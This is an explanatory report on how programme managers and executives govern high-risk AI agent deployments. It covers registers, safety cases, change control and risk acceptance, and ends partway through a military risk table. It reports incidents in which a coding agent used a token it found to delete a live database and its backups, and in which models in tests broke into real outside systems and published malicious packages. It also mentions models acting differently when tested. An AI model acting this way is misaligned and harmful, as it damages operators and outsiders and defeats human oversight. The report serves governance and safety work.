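# Executive oversight and programme management for high-risk AI agent deployments

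## What makes an agent deployment high-risk, and who is involved

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a terminal, a browser or company software. Organisations now give agents work that can do serious damage when it goes wrong, such as changing live software or probing computer networks for weaknesses. One team usually builds the agent, another tests it and a third runs it. Programme managers coordinate these teams' work and the evidence it produces. Executives decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and answer for that decision.

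### From chatbot to agent

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement to the 1970s and note that leading developers still stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises a language model that directs its own process and tool use. The difference matters little for managing risk, because both definitions describe software that takes actions.

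Suppose a developer asks a chatbot for a script to tidy up a database. The script may be wrong, even disastrously wrong, but nothing happens until the developer runs it. An agent with a login to the same database writes the script and runs it itself, so no person has a chance to catch the mistake first.

Approving the agent's plan beforehand doesn't fully restore that moment. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the language model decides which actions to take, how many, and in what order while the task is running. Whether a step is safe also depends on the steps before it. Reading a customer file and sending an email are each fine alone, but emailing a stranger straight after reading the file may be a data breach.

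On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to collect a car. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent had encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task, found an access token stored elsewhere in the system, and used it. The deletion required no confirmation, and the token's permissions were not limited.

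Nearly all of this comes from the founder, Jer Crane. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* mentions commentators who would not rule out user error. The outlets also disagree about the recovery. The Indian Express describes a partial backup with significant gaps, while Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later. By every account, though, the deletion took no special skill. A chatbot could have written the same command without doing harm, because it could not have run it.

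### Capability, access, autonomy and scale

A deployment is high-risk when the agent's capabilities, access and autonomy together could cause serious harm. Capability is what the agent can do if nothing stops it. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines access as the agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. It defines autonomy as how independently the agent acts, from deciding and executing alone (high) to stopping at frequent checkpoints for approval (low).

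An agent's capability, its access and the human checks on it have to be judged together. A mediocre model with deletion rights and no checkpoints has more ways to do damage on its own than a brilliant model with no tools, whose every output a careful person reads. Capability can also increase access, because an agent that can find a stray token or break through a weak password has more access than anybody granted it.

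That last point makes the risk harder to score. *Recursive Governance* (2026), whose examples come from finance, proposes an impact score that runs from 1, for an agent that only looks things up, to 10, for one that can write directly to a trading system with no human confirmation. A separate autonomy score runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. A third score weights the tools in the agent's declared toolset by severity. These scores seem a reasonable way to start ranking a hundred agents by risk, but they would have understated PocketOS's risk if nobody had listed the token that did the damage.

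Scale multiplies the existing risk. A failure that occurs once in ten thousand tasks is rare for a single user, but a company that runs ten thousand tasks a day can expect it about once a day. Speed also increases risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) notes that humans cannot meaningfully oversee each decision when an agent works at machine speed, and nine seconds is a fair example of that speed.

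The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "high-risk", but for a legal category that depends largely on the field of use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The ordinary meaning is broader and includes, for example, a coding agent that can delete a rental-software company's records, which would normally fall outside the legal category.

### Test runs, internal deployment and external deployment

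Agents run in three kinds of setting. In a test run, people operate the agent to find out what it does. Internal deployment is use by the staff of the company that developed the model, before or without public release. External deployment is use by customers or the public. (PocketOS was an external deployment of Claude, even though only PocketOS's own staff were using it, because PocketOS had not developed the model.)

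Outsiders can be exposed in cases other than the last of these, as Anthropic's tests showed. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the runs a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three outside organisations.

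Each exercise was a "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. One fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and the model broke into that company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

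Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The six came from three badly configured exercises, so that figure is not a true failure rate, but someone who read a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts would probably have found none of them.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the models a company uses internally can be more dangerous than its public ones because they are often more capable, they reach sensitive systems such as training infrastructure and security controls, and few outsiders examine them. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had access to an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. An agent or a rogue employee could harm people outside the company by launching a cyberattack from inside it, leaking the model,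 or corrupting the training of the next model, which the public may later use.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that developers have less reason to invest in safeguards for a tool that only staff will use. If a public product is faulty, it damages the developer's reputation and drives away customers, which gives the developer a reason to add safeguards before release. The paper acknowledges that its account of internal safeguards is speculative because companies publish so little about them. OpenAI has since provided some first-hand evidence in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access.

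### Builders, evaluators and operators

Builders make the agent and its safeguards. They know how they trained the model, which problems arose and which fixes they only partly trust, and much of this knowledge never leaves the company. Their targets tend to follow release dates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. The report describes this pressure at the level of the whole firm. The teams inside probably feel it too, though that is an inference.

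Evaluators try to make the agent fail before it is deployed. They know what got past the safeguards and how limited some of their tests are. But they usually can't test the agent where it will actually work, with its real permissions, messy data and hurried users. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evaluation gap": pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Evaluators get credit for finishing the agreed tests on time. Outside evaluators also need the developer's cooperation to get access, and presumably want to be hired again.

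The operators, who run and monitor the agent in use, know things the other two parties cannot find out from a distance, such as whether the backups sit behind the same credentials as the live data. They seldom know how the builder trained the model or which tests it nearly failed. They are rewarded for getting work done, cutting costs and keeping systems running. Every approval step slows the agent, and operators usually adopted it for its speed. Operators are not always software companies. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished television season.

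One company or person can hold several of these roles. Anthropic builds and tests Claude, and also operates it whenever its own staff use it for work. Anyone who runs a test is operating an agent for as long as the test lasts, which is why Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system in which its models run. A role can also be split between companies. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic built the model and another company built the coding tool around it. Only PocketOS could test the agent against PocketOS's own permissions and backups, so part of the evaluator's job fell to a small operator.

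### A risk that nobody holds

As far as the published account goes, nobody involved in Anthropic's test incidents was incompetent. Anthropic's prompt said that there was no internet access. Irregular, the specialist firm whose test environment it was, had machines with an open path to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two and writes that neither side knew of the faulty configuration until July, although the earliest incidents date from April. (This is Anthropic's own version. Irregular was still conducting its own investigation, and Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation.)

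In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) divide responsibility into capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). They argue that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is diffuse. This is a starting assumption of their survey of 272 experts, not a finding, and the survey concerns developers, governments and users rather than teams within a project, but the argument fits this case well. Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the network paths, and each let the harm happen by not checking. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that either clearly had the obligation to check.

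A firewall rule would have fixed this configuration error, but someone must be responsible for showing that the rule is in place before the test begins. When two capable organisations are involved, each can easily assume that the other has done it. Anthropic's remedy was to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

With three teams, there are more of these assumptions. The builders expect the operators to restrict the agent's access, the operators expect the builders' safeguards to hold, and both assume the evaluators would have found anything serious. At PocketOS, the agent had a rule against destructive commands, the token presumably had some legitimate use, and the backups existed, and each of these looked like a reason not to worry about the others.

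### Coordinating, deciding and overseeing

A programme manager coordinates several teams' linked work towards one outcome, usually without line authority over them, and so cannot order an evaluator to run another test. In the Anthropic case, a programme manager could have helped by writing down that the tests were safe only if the network was closed, making one named person responsible for that condition, and asking that person for proof before the first run. The programme manager takes the question of whether a risk is worth taking, along with the evidence, to somebody with the authority to decide it.

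The deciding executive is the senior manager with authority to approve, restrict, refuse or end a deployment. Safeguards never remove all the risk, and no test result can settle how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. Anthropic, for example, runs its capability tests without the safeguards it puts on public models, to measure what the underlying model can do. Someone who will answer for the decision has to judge whether that is worth the danger and what containment it needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) ties the judgement that risk is acceptable to the decision to release a system, but also reports researchers' calls for oversight of internal deployment. Release is too late for a first decision, because by then testers have run the model with its safeguards off and staff may have worked with it for weeks.

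The board of directors appoints the chief executive and oversees how the company is run, but it does not normally approve individual deployments. It checks whether the company has a sound way of making these decisions and whether the executives follow it when a launch date is close, and it decides whether to replace them if they don't. If the board starts approving deployments one by one, it shares in the decisions and then has to judge its own work. If it stays out of them, most of what it knows about an agent comes from the executives whose decisions it is supposed to oversee.

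## What programme managers do between the teams that build, test and run agents

Programme management is the coordination of several teams' linked work, which makes it wider than project management. A project manager finishes one defined piece of work, such as a sandbox (an isolated environment where an agent can run without affecting anything real) that the builders have promised for June. A programme manager tracks how the sandbox affects the other teams' plans. The evaluators can't begin until it works, so if it arrives two weeks late, they have to do less testing or the launch has to be postponed.

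From outside, programme management looks similar to several neighbouring roles. Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in its software. A product manager decides which bugs the agent should tackle and how programmers will use it. A safety engineer builds the filter that stops the agent from running destructive commands. A compliance officer checks the plan against the law and the company's rules. The programme manager does none of this work, but should be the first to notice that the evaluators plan to test the filter a week before it will be ready.

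Job titles follow these distinctions only loosely. *Understanding AI job roles and career path*, a General Services Administration guide for US federal agencies, describes a technical program manager as someone who manages software development teams, which sounds like ordinary line management. In the guide, a project manager handles day-to-day progress and a "project sponsor", roughly the deciding executive, makes go/no-go decisions. At Anthropic, a technical program manager may have to coordinate teams without direct authority over them. The company's product managers in the same area have a more creative job. For example, its posting for *Product Manager, Safeguards (Beneficial Deployments)* is for someone to devise and develop the safety systems.

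### What employers ask for

Very little is public about how programme managers at AI companies spend their days. Companies publish policies and test results, but rarely the registers, handover notes and change logs that would show how programme managers coordinate the work. Most of the evidence comes from job advertisements, which describe what an employer hopes the person hired will do. Anthropic's are detailed, but other laboratories may divide the work differently.

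Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* is a job posting for the person who prepares the safeguards for each model launch, mainly classifiers that automatically flag dangerous requests and answers. The holder coordinates their rollout across several platforms and writes the launch checklist, including the thresholds for alerts and the procedure for undoing the release. On launch day the holder runs the "war room", then hands monitoring over to other engineers once the launch is stable. The holder also makes real-time trade-offs between the classifiers' robustness, speed and use of computing capacity, and is responsible for "driving go/no-go calls". It is unclear from the posting whether driving a call means making it or making sure that somebody else does.

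Another job, closer to compliance, is Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, posted around July 2026. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's set of rules for when a model is safe to train, deploy and keep deployed. The program manager would maintain a single authoritative record of every model and the obligations it triggers, track the company's public commitments, gather the required reviews before each launch, and steer changes to the policy through board approval. Anthropic wants someone who can "hold a line on process while staying pragmatic" when safety obligations conflict with a launch date, but the posting lists no power to refuse a launch. The program manager's influence seems to come from finding gaps early and showing them to people who do have that power.

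In its January 2026 posting under the same title, Anthropic asked for a "pragmatic generalist" who would gather information from across the company, help to analyse risks, and look for the best balance between reducing risk and practicality. By July the emphasis had moved to trackers, report pipelines and approval papers, and Anthropic mentioned an accelerating pace of launches. The two postings may describe different jobs on the same team, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but one would expect such a shift once a company has more models and obligations than a few people can keep track of.

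Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Security* also covers the RSP's security commitments, from working out what they require to putting them in place "on aggressive timelines". Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards (Infrastructure & Evals)* covers the reliability of the monitoring and testing systems, and repairs after something breaks. *Incident Manager, Detection and Response*, an Anthropic role listed by Effective Altruism, describes a senior technical program manager who serves as incident commander, the only job here that seems to include giving orders. A single launch could involve all five of these people. They are supposed to close gaps between teams, but could easily create more among themselves unless everyone knows which of them keeps the master record.

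### From registration to the last repair

The postings and the companies' safety policies together imply a sequence of eight steps, though none of them sets out all eight.

The work starts when an operator asks to run an agent and gives the programme manager an entry for the register, a list of every agent deployment in the organisation. A useful entry records the model and its exact version, the task, the tools, the credentials, the users, and the points at which a person must approve an action. Operators need an entry for each deployment, because one model can be used in ten deployments with ten sets of permissions. Anthropic's record is organised by model, which suits a developer tracking its own obligations. The entry should also cover everything the agent could reach, not only the access it was meant to have, since the agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a token it had found.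 Without a register, an agent that a few employees set up for a small job can gain serious access before any evaluator knows about it.

Each risk then needs a risk owner, a named person rather than a team, who is answerable for keeping that risk within its agreed limit. Team leaders supply the names, and those people confirm that they accept. Skipping the confirmation is tempting, but it produces a register full of people who don't know they are responsible for a risk. In Anthropic's test incidents, nobody seems to have been clearly responsible for making sure the network was closed. Somebody also has to update the entry when an owner leaves. Anthropic asks its infrastructure programme manager to make ownership unambiguous even for fairly specific problems, such as customers' accounts being banned by mistake.

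Programme managers map the dependencies between teams. Some concern timing, since evaluators can't test a filter that the builders haven't finished. The more dangerous ones are assumptions that one team makes about another's work. So each team gives the programme manager a list of its assumptions, and the programme manager checks each one with the team responsible. At Anthropic, the launch manager has to do something like this for several platforms at once, each with its own infrastructure and timetable. Otherwise, a filter that works on one platform may be missing from another on launch day.

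Next, the teams agree what to test and when. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares AI companies' policies, found that the companies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. The programme manager has to turn "before deployment" into dates. Suppose the evaluators need ten working days, the builders need five to fix what the tests uncover, and the evaluators need three more to test the fixes. Then the builders must hand over a frozen version of the agent at least 18 working days before the decision. If they hand it over only 12 working days before, the retest gets skipped, usually without anyone having decided to skip it. The evaluators also submit their pass marks at this point, before there are any results, because a team that has just scored 93 per cent can easily find reasons why a pass mark of 95 was too strict.

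Programme managers collect evidence from all three teams. Evaluators supply results and the limits of their tests, builders describe the safeguards, and operators explain how they will monitor the agent. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes one way to organise this evidence for models with potentially catastrophic abilities. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers how the safeguards are designed and the checks that they work. An internal group of leaders reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk (what remains once the safeguards are in place) and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation.

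Programme managers condense technical findings for busy executives. Anthropic wants its RSP programme manager to be able to read a technical evaluation and turn it into a "crisp decision memo". Caveats are usually the first things cut from such a memo, such as the fact that a test ran on an older version or that nobody had time to try a particular attack. A sensible rule is that evaluators write the paragraph on limitations themselves and the programme manager may not shorten it. Otherwise the executive may approve an agent without knowing the limits of its testing.

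Approval often comes with conditions. The executive hands them to the programme manager, who gives each one an owner, a date and a required proof, and collects the proofs as they arrive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a large case of this. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then restored a more limited way to run code, and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. In August a significant number were still on hold until their environments had been moved and upgraded. (The article doesn't mention who kept the list, but with that many separate workloads somebody must have.)

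OpenAI's conditions were strong because the work couldn't restart until someone had met them. A condition that falls due after the start is much weaker. If an approval requires separate backups within 30 days, then by day 30 people rely on the agent, and switching it off over a missing backup looks like an overreaction. The programme manager can counter this by getting the executive to agree that the approval lapses if the proof doesn't arrive. That agreement is much easier to get at the outset, before people rely on the agent.

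Change control comes after launch. Builders and operators tell the programme manager about a change before they make it, the programme manager compares it with what the executive approved, and the evaluators judge whether their results still apply. This is probably the easiest step to neglect, because the people who worked on the launch have moved to the next one. Anthropic expects its launch manager to do this, handing over to engineering teams once a launch has stabilised. The handover should include the terms of the approval, because without them the engineers who inherit the agent won't know which changes they are free to make.

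Finally, after an incident, the responders write a post-mortem, an account of what happened and what needs to change, and give the resulting actions to the programme manager. Anthropic describes incidents in its safeguards systems as regular events and ranks closing these actions among the most valuable things the role does. This is plausible, because nobody's launch depends on last month's repair, so teams put it off for work due this week and the same fault comes back. An action should count as closed when someone has shown that the fix works, for instance by repeating the conditions of the incident. The programme manager should also return to the register after an incident, because an assumption it disproved in one deployment may underlie others.

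### Approval stages and safety cases

A deployment may pass an approval stage only after someone has reviewed stated evidence and a named person has agreed. Reviewers increasingly want that evidence in the form of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The method comes from older safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to decisions about developing and deploying the most capable models, including deployment to a company's own staff.

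A safety case states a conclusion and every step that leads to it, so a sceptical reader can look for the step that fails. With only a folder of test results, the reader has to work out what follows from them. Each step in a safety case rests on facts that some team controls, such as a closed network or a particular version of the model, so the programme manager can see which facts to keep watching after the approval.

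OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

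The documentation would cover alignment training (teaching the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes some of the evidence. Staff and AI agents would review the training data, teams would attack the sandboxes and the systems around them to find gaps, and the company would store records of what agents did that no one could alter. If an agent, or an engineer hiding a mistake, could edit the transcripts, they would be weak evidence for a safety case.

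卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest press account of how people would handle the safety case. After it is written, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The team behind the training run must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check that the case is true, and the team keeps a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new finding, such as a security vulnerability, undermines the case's argument.

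In programme management terms, this is a chain of handovers with a rule for reopening it. That rule may be the best part, because most approval processes are much better suited to granting approval than to detecting when it is no longer justified. The obvious weakness is that another member of the team writes the dissent, and may well share a manager and a deadline with the people whose work they are criticising.

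OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and they cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't have applied to an agent already in use inside the company or by customers. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that following them in full would put the company far ahead of current practice, but doubts that all of them together would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries in particular about the habit of listing risks one by one. A list can have an answer on every line and still omit a risk that nobody imagined, and a programme manager, whose job is largely to get lines answered, is badly placed to notice the omission.

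By November OpenAI had a broader scheme, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model advances to the next stage. Reviewers assess the model and its safeguards together, because the protections that matter change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet fully trust the model, so it relies on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Internal deployment removes much of that containment. Employees can let the model use the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on system-level controls.

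This is why one approval can't cover all three stages. Suppose the research-stage approval rested on the argument that the model can't do harm because it has no access to other systems. That argument stops applying as soon as the model is deployed internally, however good the evidence for it was. Reviewers then need evidence of how the model behaves with access, and someone has to schedule the tests for that weeks in advance.

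In its published description, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group but doesn't explain when they must be, so an outsider can't tell what evidence is compulsory at each stage or whose agreement is required. The stages are also very coarse. Moving a model from the research cluster to employees' laptops crosses a boundary and triggers a review, but giving a powerful new password to an agent that has worked inside the company for a month crosses no boundary because the agent is still in internal deployment.

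### An invented example: version A, version B and a new credential

At a hypothetical company, a coding agent answers programmers' questions about the customer database. On 1 March the evaluators finish testing version A. Its only database tool uses a read-only account on a practice copy filled with made-up customers. In 400 test tasks, version A tries to change a record three times, and the account's permissions block each attempt. On 4 March the deciding executive approves the deployment until 1 September. The approval specifies version A, read-only access and no production credential, meaning no login to the live system that customers depend on.

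The claim in the safety case is that the agent can't damage customer data. The argument is that the agent has no way to write to any database, so even a terrible decision by the model can't damage that data. The evidence is the account's permission settings and the three refused attempts.

On 18 March the builders replace version A with version B, which is faster. They tell the operators, and nobody objects because version B still has no write access. That reasoning is sound, but the 400 tests were run on version A, so nobody knows how often version B would attempt a change. The safety case now rests on the permission settings alone. Strictly speaking, the approval lapsed that day because it was for version A, although the danger has probably not grown much.

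On 2 April the operators need answers about real customers. They connect the same tool to the live database with the production credential they have available, which can both read and write. They assume this is fine because the agent passed its safety tests.

The argument no longer holds, because the account no longer blocks anything. The three blocked attempts were evidence in March that the barrier worked, but with the barrier gone in April, they matter because they show that version A tried to alter data roughly once in every 130 tasks. The evaluators tested only one of the four possible combinations of version and access level. The combination now running differs from it in both version and access, although each team changed only one of these and had a decent reason.

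The company's records on the evening of 2 April look like this:

| Record | Kept by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report | Evaluators | Version A, read-only account, practice data |
| Release log | Builders | Version B since 18 March |
| Tool list | Operators | "Database query", no change since launch |
| Credential log | Operators | Write access to the live database since 2 April |
| Register entry | Programme manager | *Approved:* version A, read-only, no production credential. *Running:* version B, write access to live data |

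The evaluation report, the release log and the credential log are all accurate, and someone reading any one of them would see nothing wrong. The tool list is misleading because the tool has kept its name while what it can do has changed completely. The problem is visible in the register entry, which lists the approved configuration next to the running one.

This works only if the second half of the entry, which records the running configuration, is up to date. If the programme manager relies on people remembering to report changes, both halves will probably still show version A and read-only access. The running configuration should therefore come straight from the release system and the credential store. Better still, the credential store could refuse to issue any login that an agent's approval doesn't cover. The operators would then have found out about the mismatch on 2 April, before the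 agent did anything.

When the programme manager sees the mismatch, they mark the approval as lapsed, tell the deciding executive, and ask the operators to withdraw the credential. Once read-only access to practice data is restored, the evaluators can rerun the 400 tasks on version B with little difficulty. If the operators still want live data, a read-only login to the live database would remove the danger of deletion, but it would raise a privacy question that didn't arise when the customers were made up. If they want the agent to write data, that is a different deployment and needs a new safety case.

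The hard part of change control is deciding which changes should end an approval. If every change did, correcting a typo in the agent's instructions would require another round of tests, and people would soon stop reporting changes. The teams can agree a short list of triggers in advance: a new model version, a new tool or credential, a new kind of data, the removal of a human check, or a large increase in use. Evaluators should judge borderline cases, since the team making a change nearly always thinks it's minor. The fixed end date of 1 September covers changes that nobody in the company made. By then, attackers may have learned new methods, or the database may hold more sensitive data than it did in March.

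### May the person who owns the date declare the evidence complete?

A programme manager who is responsible for the delivery date has a reason to want the safety file finished by then. Anthropic's job postings give mixed evidence on whether the same person may declare it finished. The launch manager comes close to combining both responsibilities, owning the readiness of the safeguards from start to finish, making trade-offs under time pressure and driving the go/no-go calls. A separate RSP programme manager gathers the reviews and confirms that the launch meets the policy's standard.

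The main argument for combining the delivery and safety roles is that the person who runs the schedule knows which test was cut short and which reviewer signed without reading the appendix. A separate checker sees only the file, which doesn't show these problems. Someone responsible for both also has a selfish reason to book the evaluators early, because a safety failure in the last week would make them miss their own launch date. If the roles are separate, the delivery manager can treat safety as someone else's problem and ask for a quick signature after the product is finished and the launch announced. On launch day, there may also be no time for two people to confer. If a filter begins blocking thousands of harmless requests, someone has to decide within minutes whether to loosen it.

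One reason to separate responsibility for schedule from responsibility for safety is that safety evidence is hardly ever clearly complete or incomplete. Typically, a test has run on most of the tasks, or on a nearly final version. Someone has to judge whether that counts as done, and a person who has promised a date will lean towards yes, without being dishonest and probably without noticing. NASA ran into this conflict when its Space Shuttle programme managers were responsible for both schedule and safety.

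Inside accounts of this pressure at AI companies are rare, but one came from David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch and resigned in October 2026. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and by then it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Robinson's account supports the worry about hurry, but it doesn't settle the question of job design, because he blamed the company's culture, and a separate safety file manager would face the same pressure in the culture he describes.

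Anthropic has at least considered hiring someone dedicated to questioning its plans for meeting the RSP. A 2024 posting for a Risk Manager, copied on The Rundown AI's job board, describes a role working closely with the policy's technical program manager while the company stress-tested those plans and developed ways to assess them independently. It is unclear whether the role still exists.

The two roles may also be unequal in practice, even if they are separate on paper. Anthropic advertised the launch manager's job at $290,000 to $365,000 a year and the July version of the RSP job at $190,000 to $235,000, so the person responsible for upholding the process would earn at least $55,000 less than the person driving the launch. Technical jobs pay more almost everywhere, and salary isn't authority, but seniority would probably play some part in who gives way if the two disagreed an hour before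 a launch.

Much of the disagreement goes away once "complete" has a definite meaning. It can mean that every item on an agreed list is in the file. A programme manager focused on delivery can safely declare this because anyone else can check it, provided the list was written before the rush to meet the deadline and the programme manager can't quietly remove items. "Complete" can also mean that the items are good enough to support the decision. Evaluators should declare this in writing, rather than the person responsible for the deadline, and anything unfinished should go to the executive marked as unfinished.

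The first declaration is never sufficient, as the invented company shows. On 2 April its file had every item on the list, including an evaluation report, a signed approval and a safety case, but someone still had to ask whether the documents described the agent that was running. A large laboratory can give that question to an evaluator with no stake in the launch, but a company of six people may have nobody to spare. The easiest substitute is probably to fix the list of required evidence before anyone promises a date, and to send a copy to somebody outside the project who will notice if the list gets shorter.

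## What an executive decides when accepting risk

Suppose the operators at the invented company do want their coding agent to change records in the live customer database. The builders add a monitor that halts suspicious commands, the evaluators test version B with write access, and the programme manager sends the complete file to the deciding executive. The agent could still destroy customers' records, and the executive has to decide whether the company will run it anyway.

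### Residual risk, and what counts as accepting it

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the current safeguards in place, but it is easily mistaken for the risk that will remain once all the work is finished. The previous edition of MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety, defined it roughly that way, as the risk left after engineers had used or exhausted every means of reducing it. The current edition drops the term. A briefing published by NDIA, a US defence-industry association, links this change to a 2007 policy that someone must accept a risk before any people or equipment are exposed to it. Testing a prototype can put people in danger long before the engineers have finished. Similarly, if an AI agent's monitor will not be in place until June, the residual risk in May is the risk of running the agent without it.

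Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed with a stated residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. Several common office habits resemble risk acceptance but don't meet this definition.

Suppose the programme manager emails the executive that the agent will have write access from Monday, and the executive reads the email but doesn't answer. The executive knows about the risk but hasn't decided anything, and the operators may well take the silence as consent.

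An executive's signature accepts a risk only if the form states what the risk is. If the form reads "all required tests complete", the executive can sign it truthfully without learning what the tests failed to rule out, and the signature confirms only that people followed the procedure.

Owning a safeguard, owning a risk and accepting a risk are separate responsibilities. The engineer who runs the monitor is responsible for whether it works. The risk owner is responsible for the whole risk of lost records, which also depends on backups and passwords, and must speak up when that risk exceeds its agreed limit. Neither has the authority to decide that the limit is tolerable. If the company doesn't make this clear, the engineer may be told after an accident that they accepted whatever the monitor missed.

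A company can set a general limit, such as no more than one serious data loss in ten years, without accepting any particular risk. OpenAI states its limit in words rather than numbers. It won't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and for a "Critical" model the same requirement applies during development. Someone still has to judge whether a given model meets that requirement. The record of that decision should name the limit it relies on, because one company can have two. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to address legal duties, warns that its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the older framework's.

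General limits applied to each agent also don't cap their combined risk. Ten agents that each just meet a limit of one serious loss in ten years will together cause an average of one a year. An executive who approves deployments one at a time may never see that total unless the programme manager adds it up from the register.

### What the record has to contain

An acceptance record is usable if a stranger could read it six months later and tell whether it still covers the running agent. Here is a draft for the invented company, beside wording that would fail this test.

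| Entry | Useless | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Coding agent approved" | Version B, write access to the live customer database, up to 2,000 sessions a day |
| Evidence | "Passed safety testing" | 100,000 test sessions without serious harm; the monitor stopped 45 of 50 planted attacks |
| Uncertainty | "Some risk remains" | The tests can't exclude 3 harmful sessions in 100,000, and used made-up customers |
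| Conditions | "Subject to monitoring" | Monitor running, and backups held under separate credentials, before the first session |
| Expiry | "Reviewed periodically" | Ends on 1 September, or earlier if the model, tools or credentials change |
| Named person | "Approved by leadership" | The name of the executive who decided, and the date |

The uncertainty entry is the most likely to be meaningless, because "some risk remains" is true of any deployment and commits nobody to anything. The entry should describe what the evidence leaves unresolved, specifically enough for an executive to object to it. Naming a person matters because when an entire leadership team approves something, each member can sincerely remember it as a decision the others made.

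A refusal needs a record too. Without one, someone can resubmit the same request a month later under a new title, and nobody can check whether the original problem still exists.

### How the US military delegates acceptance

No chief executive can personally accept every small risk, so large organisations delegate. The US military has had written rules for this for decades. Its current standard is MIL-STD-882E. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, dates the latest text to September 2023. DeLuca (2024) described plans for a Revision F, if the military approved one, but the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cites 882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May.

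Engineers rate each hazard twice, for how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The standard has four severity categories and six probability levels, the last of which, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. The two ratings together give a risk level, as NDIA sets out in its briefing:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
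| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

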